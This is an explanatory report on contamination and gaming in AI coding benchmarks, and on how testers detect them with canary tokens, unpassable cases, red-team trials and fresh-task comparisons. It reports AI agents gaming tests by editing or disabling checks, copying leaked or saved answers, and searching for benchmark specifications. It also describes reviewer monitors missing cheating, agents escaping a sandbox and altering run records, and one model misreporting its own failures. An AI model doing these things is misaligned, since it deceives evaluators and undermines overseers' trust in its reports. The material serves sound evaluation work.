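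A model that reproduces the canary string may have learned it from a blog post about canary strings, without seeing any tasks. Reproducing the string therefore shows that the developer's filter let it through, but is weaker evidence that the model saw the tasks. Failing to reproduce it is weak evidence that the training data was clean, because the model may have seen the string without memorising it, or the developer may have deleted the string and kept the tasks. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted secret strings in training data and found that memorisation increased with repetition and depended on how the surrounding text presented the string.

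Models may also remember a string imperfectly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, first looks for an exact copy of its string $t$ and then for near copies. For each passage $w$ of the same length, it calculates

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)},$$

where $\text{lev}$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one into the other. The string has 28 characters, but 22 of them are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that knows this pattern and makes up the last six characters would reach a similarity of at least 0.79. Any threshold below that would cause false alarms, which a completely random string would avoid.

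AgentFairBench puts the same string in its public files and its private test items. When a model reproduces the string, outsiders can rarely establish that the private items leaked, because they would have to know that the model's developer never had the public files. A separate string for the private items would make the source of a leak much clearer.

### What a private test prevents

A private test keeps its tasks out of training data, but systems can get the answers in other ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types, ordered so that each gets past the main safeguard against the one before it. The examples here apply these types to coding tests.

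| Type | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The car-hire specification and its expected prices are in the training data, perhaps reworded. | Keep the test private. |
| Derivative | The test is private, but one task comes from a public bug report, and the training data includes the report and the fix. | Track where tasks come from, and write tasks that combine several sources. |
| Temporal | The test asks which part of a 2024 program has an undiscovered fault, but the training data includes the 2025 announcement of that fault. | Ask about things that nobody knew when training ended. |
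| Distributional | The tasks are new but follow a pattern that the model has practised many times. | Change names, numbers and structure without changing the skill the task requires. |
| Acquired | The agent finds the answer during the run. | Isolate the agent and review the record of its run. |

The types are useful as a checklist but hard to apply consistently. Two independent coders applied a scheme covering these types and other reporting practices to 29 documents, mostly evaluation papers and developers' reports. Their median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mainly disagreed about when a category applied.

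Keeping a test private also makes independent verification harder, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Outsiders could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench because its tasks were public. The makers of a private benchmark need to pay independent reviewers to look for such faults.

The makers of a closed platform can see every request a tester sends. If the platform also hosts the finished app, its server logs may record each action of the browser agent that scores the app. If customers can export their code, the tester can run the app on another server. Otherwise, the tester should assume that the platform's makers could reconstruct the test workflows after the first round.

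### Limiting submissions and replacing tasks

Repeated scores can help an agent work out the answer during a run, as well as helping developers choose among variants. In one case from the EdgeBench benchmark, agents used repeated feedback to reconstruct a hidden target, which raised the score by 0.835 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The tester can limit the number of scored submissions and return only a total score, without saying which tasks failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions to raise its score. The models see only the training cases, and the system records only the overall pass rate for the held-out cases. In one test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general,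 but the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed.

Replacing tasks regularly limits how long a leak is useful. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. They suggest keeping some tasks stable, so that scores remain comparable over time, and adding recent ones. New tasks cost money, though, and they don't help much if they come from the same generator as the old ones. A language model can write new tasks cheaply, but those tasks may favour systems with similar tendencies, so Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using several models.

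### Why private benchmarks also saturate

A benchmark can stay private and still lose its ability to separate the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between its top models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. They studied 60 text benchmarks with an index that compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

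$$I = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right].$$

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and public and private benchmarks did not differ significantly. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data doesn't prevent saturation.

That conclusion is too strong, because the sample included 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated but only a quarter of private ones, a random sample of four private benchmarks would still include two or more saturated ones 26% of the time. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

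The index also depends on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself. For a benchmark with 400 items and top scores of 90% and 86%, this gives an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the full number of items, the index is 0.05, which counts as low. When the researchers recalculated the index for all 60 benchmarks using the full number, only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

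A benchmark can saturate without gaming, for example when five good systems have all mastered the apps in an easy test. Gaming can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If one developer trains on leaked answers and moves 20 points ahead of the fifth system, the saturation index falls and the test seems to separate the systems well. A private test could prevent that false lead even if it saturates as quickly as a public one.

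### Questions that models can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing test questions in a form that a model can answer but can't use for training. Training requires the text itself, because a language model is trained to predict each token from the tokens before it. But once a model has processed a question, it can answer using only the numbers called "keys" and "values" that each layer stores for every token, plus one further set of numbers for the last token. The benchmark would publish these numbers in place of the question, along with the correct answer in plain text.

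The method has to meet three conditions. Recovering the question from the numbers must be too difficult or expensive to be worthwhile. The model must give about the same answer as it would from the text. And evaluators must be able to translate the numbers for other models, because each model represents text differently.

The first two conditions conflict. A model that can respond as though it had read the question can probably also restate it. Translation adds another difficulty, since a low score might reflect a poor translation.

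The proposal is not yet a working benchmark, and it would suit short questions better than app-building. An agent that builds an app repeats much of the text of the request in its plans and code, so that text would soon reappear in its records. Testers also cannot load the numbers into a closed platform's models.

### Answers found during the run

Controls on training data can't stop an agent from finding answers while it works. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found in its own evaluation records. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the solution, such as a fix someone has published online. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by switching off a check that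 should have failed.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | They found published solutions online. | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | They looked up later versions of the code. | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | They disabled checks or wrote code specifically for the tests. | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on vulnerable software) | They disrupted the target without using the intended weakness. | At least 4.8% |

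These averages hide differences between models. All the cases in the third row came from o4-mini, which cheated successfully on five of 498 tasks, or 1%. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restored the original files first.

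*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found far higher rates on some benchmarks. The study examined 2,385 run records from 15 benchmarks for credit that did not depend on the ability under test. On Frontier Science, 67% of the records contained such credit, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 records did. Five sets of records contained no cases.

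The Frontier Science figure covers only the 494 successful runs out of 960, so the share of all attempts was about 34%. The agents also mostly used ordinary web search, which Shao and colleagues count because the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can derive the answer. NIST similarly says in *Background* that the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. The 21.7% that Shao and colleagues report for SWE-bench Verified doesn't show how common the problem is, because they selected suspicious runs in advance.

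In five cases, scores with and without the shortcut could be compared, and they differed by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are only the cases where a comparison happened to be available, so they don't show the average effect. In the most extreme case, the scoring program gave full marks to an empty submission, a fault that can raise scores even when a system doesn't cheat.

Shao and colleagues group the weaknesses into five kinds and recommend a control for each. The car-hire examples are invented.

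| Weakness | Car-hire example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer | The reference program is online. | Use solutions that nobody has published, and remove clues to the source. |
| Readable hidden files | The expected prices are in a folder that the agent can open. | Keep answers and scoring software on a separate machine. |
| Predictable generator | The program that makes the test cases repeats a simple pattern. | Hide and vary its settings. |
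| Revealing feedback | The agent gets an exact score after every change. | Limit the number and detail of the scores. |
| Faulty scoring | An app that doesn't load gets full marks. | Check that the app works, start each run from a clean state, and try to fool the scorer before using it. |

### Canary tokens

Even a careful tester may overlook a route to the answers. To detect when an agent has found one, Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canary tokens, which are random values hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent's output contains one, the agent has reached a part of the environment that should have been closed to it, and its score is unreliable.

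For the car-hire test, the token could be a wrong price in a decoy answer file. The file might list 317.43 euros for a ten-day hire at age 22, when the correct price under the specification is 315. A developer who follows the specification would never arrive at 317.43, so if the app charges that price, the agent almost certainly copied it from the file. The tester should generate new values for every run, because an old token could end up in training data. Using a different value in each location also shows which part of the environment the agent reached.

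An agent may come across a token by accident, such as when searching every file for the word "price". Shao and colleagues did not count runs in which the agent opened a hidden file but did not use it. A token is therefore evidence of access if it appears in the run record and of use if it appears in the finished app. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the agent did not find the answers, because it may have found them in a place without a token.

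### Unpassable cases

Wahi discovered by accident that unpassable cases can expose agents that copy answers. In a set of 47 contract-review cases, one faulty case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible analysis would do that, yet some runs passed all 47. The agents had found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. Without access to those files, the pass rate was 68.1%. Agents that used saved answers also scored 100% on other sets of cases, where scores without those answers were as low as 35.3%.

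A tester can plant such a case deliberately and leave it out of the score. One is enough to catch an agent that copies every answer, but it would probably miss an agent that cheats only occasionally. If an agent cheats on a share $c$ of the tasks, independently and without recognising the trap, then $m$ unpassable cases catch it with probability

$$1 - (1-c)^m.$$

With $c = 5\%$, one case catches the agent 5% of the time, 20 cases catch it 64% of the time, and catching it 95% of the time takes 59 cases.

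*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat by making every task impossible to pass honestly. It altered the visible tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. In the car-hire example, one version would change the expected price of a three-day hire at age 22 from 105 to 110 euros. The other would keep the original test and add the new one, so the same hire would have to cost both amounts. Agents were told to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

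A language model made the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the unrepaired code and the original fix failed the altered tests. They removed tasks where either one passed, which were 8.8% of those with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. This left 349 tasks in each version.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the tasks with contradictory tests, the pass rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one changed value. The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while the OpenAI models used a wider range of methods.

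These models are now old. The rates also don't show how much cheating inflates ordinary scores, because an honest agent can't pass any of these tasks, and the agents could read and edit the tests, which most app-building benchmarks keep hidden. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them and preserved honest performance, but other ways of cheating still worked.

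On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% of the tasks. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Clear rules and a way to report a broken task are therefore worth including. But as Angulo and colleagues argue, a tester can't certify a score based on instructions alone, because that assumes the system obeyed them.

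An agent can pass a supposedly unpassable case without cheating. When the tests were hidden, few agents passed, and most of those seemed to have written flexible code that allowed for unexpected tests. Before treating a pass as evidence of cheating, the tester should read the code and check whether an honest solution could have passed.

### Trial runs by agents told to cheat

Before the real test, the tester can ask a capable agent to get a high score without doing the work, then fix each weakness it exploits. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite an audit in which agents given such instructions found ways to cheat on every task in benchmarks that included SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

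They suggest setting a budget for these trials. For example, if an agent has spent $10,000 without finding a way to cheat, the tester might consider the environment secure enough. The result is more convincing if honest solutions cost much less than the budget, because cheating would then cost more than solving the task honestly. A newer agent may still find a method that the first one missed, so the tester should repeat the trial whenever the tasks, harness or scoring software change, and when much stronger systems take the test.

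These trials are harder to run on a platform because its makers control the environment. The tester can still attack the scoring process, for example by submitting apps that display the right messages but store no data.

### Reviewing run records

A run record lists an agent's messages, commands and results, and reviewers can search it for cheating that set off no alarm. CAISI had too many records for people to read them all, so it had several language models read each one together with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model scored its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted findings that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

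AI reviewers miss many cases of cheating, especially in complicated tasks. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review runs that had passed ImpossibleBench tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, an agent had given priority to the wrong setting and claimed this was for compatibility with older software. In Shao and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer caught 29 of the 38 runs in which an agent had copied a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest runs.

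When cheating is rare, even a good reviewer produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest runs. It will flag 18 real cases and about 100 honest ones, so about 15% of its flags will be correct. Someone has to check each flag before the tester removes a score or accuses a system of cheating.

The agent's own record may also be incomplete or false. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend monitoring file access, tool use and code generation from outside the agent's environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators found altered run records.

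### Systems that notice the test

An agent that recognises a test may avoid any traps in it or look for the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that some agents working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, began to recognise the test after processing about 30 million tokens. These agents then searched the web for the benchmark's specification.

A model's statement that it is being tested is poor evidence that it has recognised a test. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often mistook real situations for tests. While editing a real newsletter, for example, it treated the date, November 2025, as part of a fictional scenario. A reviewer who searched transcripts for such remarks would therefore flag many ordinary conversations.

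Traps are harder to recognise when they look like ordinary parts of the task. An unpassable case should have the same length and format as the others, and a decoy answer file should have a plausible name. The strict instructions that reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench warned agents that the tests might be wrong. Few customers would think to give that warning, so testers should also run the tasks without it to find out how a system behaves for customers.

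## Measuring and reporting the benchmark-specific part of a score

None of these defences works completely, so a reader still has to estimate how much of a score would carry over to other tasks. The most direct method is to test the system on new tasks of the same kind and measure how far its score falls.

Suppose an app-building platform gets 80 of the 100 apps in a public benchmark right. A tester then writes 100 new specifications, and the platform gets 68 right. Overfitting or gaming could explain the 12-point gap, but so could harder specifications, a change in the test procedure or chance.

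### Building the fresh set

The new specifications should follow the same rules as the old ones, with a similar mix of apps, about as many features per app and the same scoring. They should describe new apps, because a platform that has memorised a habit tracker would also pass a reworded version. A benchmark-specific gain can still raise scores on both sets, as it did on the two halves of MuSR in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment. The gap between old and new scores may therefore be too small if the same people or the same generator produced both sets. Having different people write the new set reduces this problem but makes it harder to match the old set's difficulty.

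To compare the difficulty of the two sets, the tester can ask a few developers to build apps from both without telling them which is which. The tester can also run systems released before the public benchmark, provided they can do a fair share of the tasks. A system that fails nearly all the public tasks can't score much lower on the new ones, however hard they are.

The tester then runs both sets in the same harness, in mixed order, with the same time limit and number of attempts. The public tasks have to be rerun because a published score may come from a different setup. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables that AI companies published with their new models. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model, a difference about twice the gap the tester is trying to explain.

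### How much a 12-point gap can show

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of tasks passed in the two sets, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of tasks. The standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{100}} \approx 0.061.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 0 to 24 points. The benchmark-specific gain could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a quarter of the platform's public score. With 400 tasks in each set and the same pass rates, the standard error halves and the interval narrows to about 6 to 18 points.

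Running the same 100 tasks four times helps less than adding 300 new ones, because repeats don't average out the luck of task selection. Even a much larger test can't show whether the score gap comes from harder tasks.

### Comparing the drop with other systems

Reference systems can help separate difficulty from benchmark-specific gains. Suppose the tester runs one on the same tasks and gets these results:

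| | Public tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Reference system | 75 | 66 | 9 |
| Platform's lead | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Only 3 points of the drop are specific to the platform. Both systems lost the other 9 points, which may be because the new tasks are harder or because both had adapted to the public benchmark. The best references are therefore systems that can't have adapted to it, such as older models or models whose makers publish their training data. If those also lose 9 points, the new tasks are probably harder.

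The references should have public scores close to the platform's, because the raw drops of weak and strong systems aren't comparable. The same rise in difficulty might lower a middling system's score from 50% to 38% but a strong system's only from 90% to 85%.

The 3 points are also uncertain. Because both systems attempted the same tasks, the tester can count the tasks on which they differed. Let $b$ be the number that only the platform passed and $c$ the number that only the reference passed. The variance of the platform's lead on a set of $n$ tasks is

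$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right].$$

If $b$ and $c$ are 12 and 7 on the public tasks and 10 and 8 on the fresh ones, adding the two variances gives a standard error of 6.1 points for the 3-point difference, and an interval from −9 to 15. Ignoring the pairing would widen the margin of error from 12 points to 17. Even with pairing, the tester would need about 1,600 tasks in each set to reduce the margin to 3 points.

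So this test gives no good reason to accuse the platform's makers of anything. But if the fresh tasks resemble the apps a buyer needs, 68% is still the better forecast, with an interval of about 59% to 77%.

### GSM1k and fresh tests for coding

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known fresh-test comparison in school mathematics. It introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers disagreed. They then dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

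They checked in several ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from a set that also held four GSM8K problems, and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems in the same time, so the new problems were probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Chance could explain a gap of about 3 points for a model scoring near 80%, but not the largest drops. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models scored lower on GSM1k across nearly all sizes and versions. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised GSM8K.

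But the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. Overfitted models had real ability too. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

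GSM1k was a good test for memorised problems, but a poor one for training on the format, because its new problems have the same format as those in GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models lost their 19-point lead over older models on GSM8K once every model had been trained on similar problems. Most of the benefit of such training would carry over to GSM1k.

In coding, recent fresh tests often replace an old benchmark instead of matching its tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) has 100 tasks that experts wrote for the benchmark. Its makers keep 76 private and checked the tasks for similarity against 93 public benchmark datasets. These steps protect well against leaks, but the gap between a model's scores on SWE-bench and *ExpertCrowd-SWE* doesn't measure a benchmark-specific gain, because the tasks differ in more than their age. Comparing scores on the 24 public tasks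 and the 76 private ones will be fairer once the public ones have been online for a while, but for a system that passes about 70% of both, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 21 points.

Some coding studies have come closer to a matched comparison. Chen and colleagues' test of renamed repositories included 110 tasks from after a model's release, which helped them separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. Another approach compares familiar and unfamiliar tasks within one benchmark. In a 2024 study of HumanEval and MBPP, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to a model's training data and those least similar, as cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). This method needs no new tasks, but problems that are common in training data may also be easier, so the gaps probably overstate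 the effect of familiarity.

### Using other benchmarks as a check

Writing hundreds of tasks is expensive, so a reader may want to compare a score with results on existing benchmarks, but the benchmarks' names are a poor guide to which ones to use. In a study of 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests rank models in much the same way. They also looked at 39 safety benchmarks and found that tests of the same concept often ranked models quite differently. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a common test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a commercial model.

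In some cases, benchmarks gave more similar results when they shared a format, such as multiple choice, than when they tested the same concept. A system that does well on one coding benchmark and badly on another may therefore have a problem with the format. Before treating such a result as a sign of gaming, a reader can check whether the two benchmarks usually rank other systems similarly.

The research group Epoch AI used a large collection of benchmarks to look for gaming across the industry, and found little. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their model predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

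$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

To test for gaming, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks from 2024 onward into two groups. They called a benchmark "optimised-for" if at least one of eight leading AI developers had published a result on it, as with SWE-bench Verified, and "not optimised-for" if none had. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from 9 optimised-for benchmarks and once from 10 of the others. If developers had mainly raised their scores on the tests they advertise, the first estimate should be clearly higher.

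To put the two estimates on the same scale, the researchers included one shared benchmark in both groups and fixed its difficulty. They repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimised-for group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the pace the study measured. For each shared benchmark, the researchers then split the benchmarks at random 100 times. Random splits produced differences at least as large between 10% and 37% of the time, so the result was not statistically significant.

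This is serious evidence against the view that recent progress is mostly an artefact of gaming. If it were, models would score much lower on the benchmarks that developers don't advertise. The strongest models' results on GSM1k are also evidence against this view.

The test can detect gains that differ between models, but it largely misses a gain that all of them share. Suppose every model gains 0.5 units on a benchmark of difficulty 2. Since $C_m + 0.5 - 2 = C_m - 1.5$, the equation fits just as well if no model gained anything and the benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5. The shared benchmark doesn't solve this, because the difficulties of all the others can still shift.

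It could also miss gaming by a few developers, because the result is an average over many models. The grouping is crude, since a benchmark counts as optimised-for even if most developers ignored it, while one that developers trained for without publishing a score counts as not optimised-for. With only 19 benchmarks, a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The findings are less informative for an app-builder's customers than for someone following AI models in general. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure models, so they left out systems tuned heavily for one benchmark, including the many special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. Readers would most expect to find tailoring in those systems.

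### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI uses the same statistical method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one number. It has also given models some of its staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded the results against the standards they set for employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task, and anything lower means that a person would have to reject or revise the work.

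The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two were also close on the index, where Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra.

In November, Epoch tested the next pair of models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models met the employee standard.

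A benchmark-specific gain for GPT-6.2 Astra could explain this, but so could ordinary differences in skill, which a single index number doesn't show. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. Work at Epoch may require more of what the Claude models are good at.

The 17-point gap could also be due to chance, since a few tasks can easily produce a gap that large. If we assume that the November round had 11 tasks and that the lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 34 points.

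The real-work result is compatible with Ho and colleagues' finding. The benchmarks in their not-optimised-for group still had clear instructions and, in most cases, answers that a program could mark. A model that had become unusually good at such tasks would look equally strong in both groups and weaker at open-ended work. Hong and colleagues describe a failure at open-ended work in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so small that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

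Buyers should try a platform on a few real projects before relying on an index. This trial needs as much care as a benchmark, which means writing down the standards beforehand and having the results graded by a person who doesn't know which platform produced them.

### Comparisons that rest on a few apps

App-building benchmarks often have very few tasks. SWE-WebDevBench covers three domains. AfterQuery's *App-Bench* compared ten tools in December 2025 on six apps, including a hospital dashboard and a pharmacy system. Two developers separately tested every app against a list of 20 to 40 required features and settled any disagreements together. The platform Orchids came first with 76.8%, followed by Claude Code with 67.5% and v0 with 64.9%.

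The published percentages all fit a total of 151 features, so Orchids led Claude Code by 14 features. The 95% interval for that lead would run from about −1 to 19 percentage points if the features were independent. They aren't, because an app with a broken login also fails every feature that requires logging in. An average app has about 25 features, so one app that won't start lowers a tool's score by about 17 points.

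It is safer to treat the test as six observations. If the lead varied between apps with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 21 points, more than twice the lead. The test still separates Orchids from Lovable, which scored 25.8%, but it can't establish the order of the top three.

App-Bench also gave each tool three attempts per app and counted only the best, which favours tools with inconsistent results. In AfterQuery's example, a tool that implements 25, 0 and 30 of 40 features scores 75%, although its average is 46%. The expected best of three attempts is about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. A tool with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points would therefore score about 64%, while one with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 20 points would score about 69%.

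AfterQuery observed more variation among coding assistants such as Claude Code than among app-building platforms, so the best-of-three rule probably helped the assistants. That score may be useful to a customer willing to build an app three times and compare the results, but someone who will use the first version needs the average. AfterQuery discloses the rule, but reporting both scores would serve readers better.

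### What to publish with a score

Ganhotra argues for a single norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every score should come with a record of how reviewers checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what its makers did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the report should also give a score for that part.

OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Verified, and then on SWE-Bench Pro, prompted this proposal. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders could not remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the scores. Developers have also continued to advertise scores that they knew might reflect memorisation. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and added that "labs have noted evidence of memorization."

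Companies' private benchmarks give readers even less to check. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its internal Expert-SWE test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them. Ganhotra would hold these scores to the same standard. OpenAI can meet it without publishing the tasks by letting outside reviewers examine them and publishing the reviewers' findings.

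A report on the invented platform could look like this. The last five rows refer to the fresh tasks.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and harness | Public version of 2 December 2026, default settings, five hours per app, no human help |
| Attempts and variants | One attempt per task. The testers tried one configuration. The platform's makers have not said how many they tried on the public tasks. |
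| Public and fresh scores | 80% and 68%. The gap is 12 points (95% interval 0 to 24). A reference system dropped by 9. |
| Canary requirements | Met 11 of 20, and 15 of 20 with the rules spelled out |
| Prompt styles | Formal 68%, chatty 66%, terse 57% (worst) |
| Audit | Two reviewers checked all 100 tasks and found unfair checks in five. |
| Score on the cleaned subset | 66 of 95, or 69.5% |
| Who ran and paid for the test | Names, employers, funders and what each of them sells |

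A report should describe the harness in the most detail. Around the start of September 2026, four companies announced scores of 67.4% to 75.4% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appear to be the best. Marie found that the comparison tables combined companies' own runs with figures from leaderboards and rivals' announcements. Quoting a rival's published score is acceptable if the setup is the same, but a company may tune the harness for its own model and compare the result with an older, untuned run of a rival's model. The report should state the prompts, tools, time limits and retry rules for every system in a table, and the source of each score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises reporting cost alongside accuracy, because a higher score may only reflect a larger budget.

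The number of variants matters because the best of many variants is likely to owe part of its score to luck. Testers of a closed platform usually can't learn this number, in which case "not disclosed" is a useful entry. Canary results belong on their own line because a platform could fail most canary items and still lose only a few points overall. The worst-style score shows a weakness that an average would hide.

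An audit should look for errors in both directions. *TestJack* examined 4,487 solutions that had passed five coding benchmarks. An AI agent compared each solution with the request and wrote new tests for anything the solution seemed to have missed. The original fix also had to pass each new test. The tests showed that 1,545 solutions (34.4%) violated their requests, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

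This method can only lower a score, because it excludes solutions that failed. Aggarwal and Hu loosened unfair tests and regraded failed patches, which can only raise a score. A report that includes just one of these corrections will be biased, so auditors should check a random sample of both passes and failures. This check is still needed with fresh tasks, because if the public and fresh tests are equally weak, the gap between their scores may be small while both scores are far too high.

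A thorough audit is practical even for a large benchmark. For the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on the problems that AI agents had flagged, or about 33 minutes for each of the 731 original tasks. Dan and colleagues also published a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, because the best systems now solve nearly all the others. A system that passes half of these 51 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between scores on the subset mean little.

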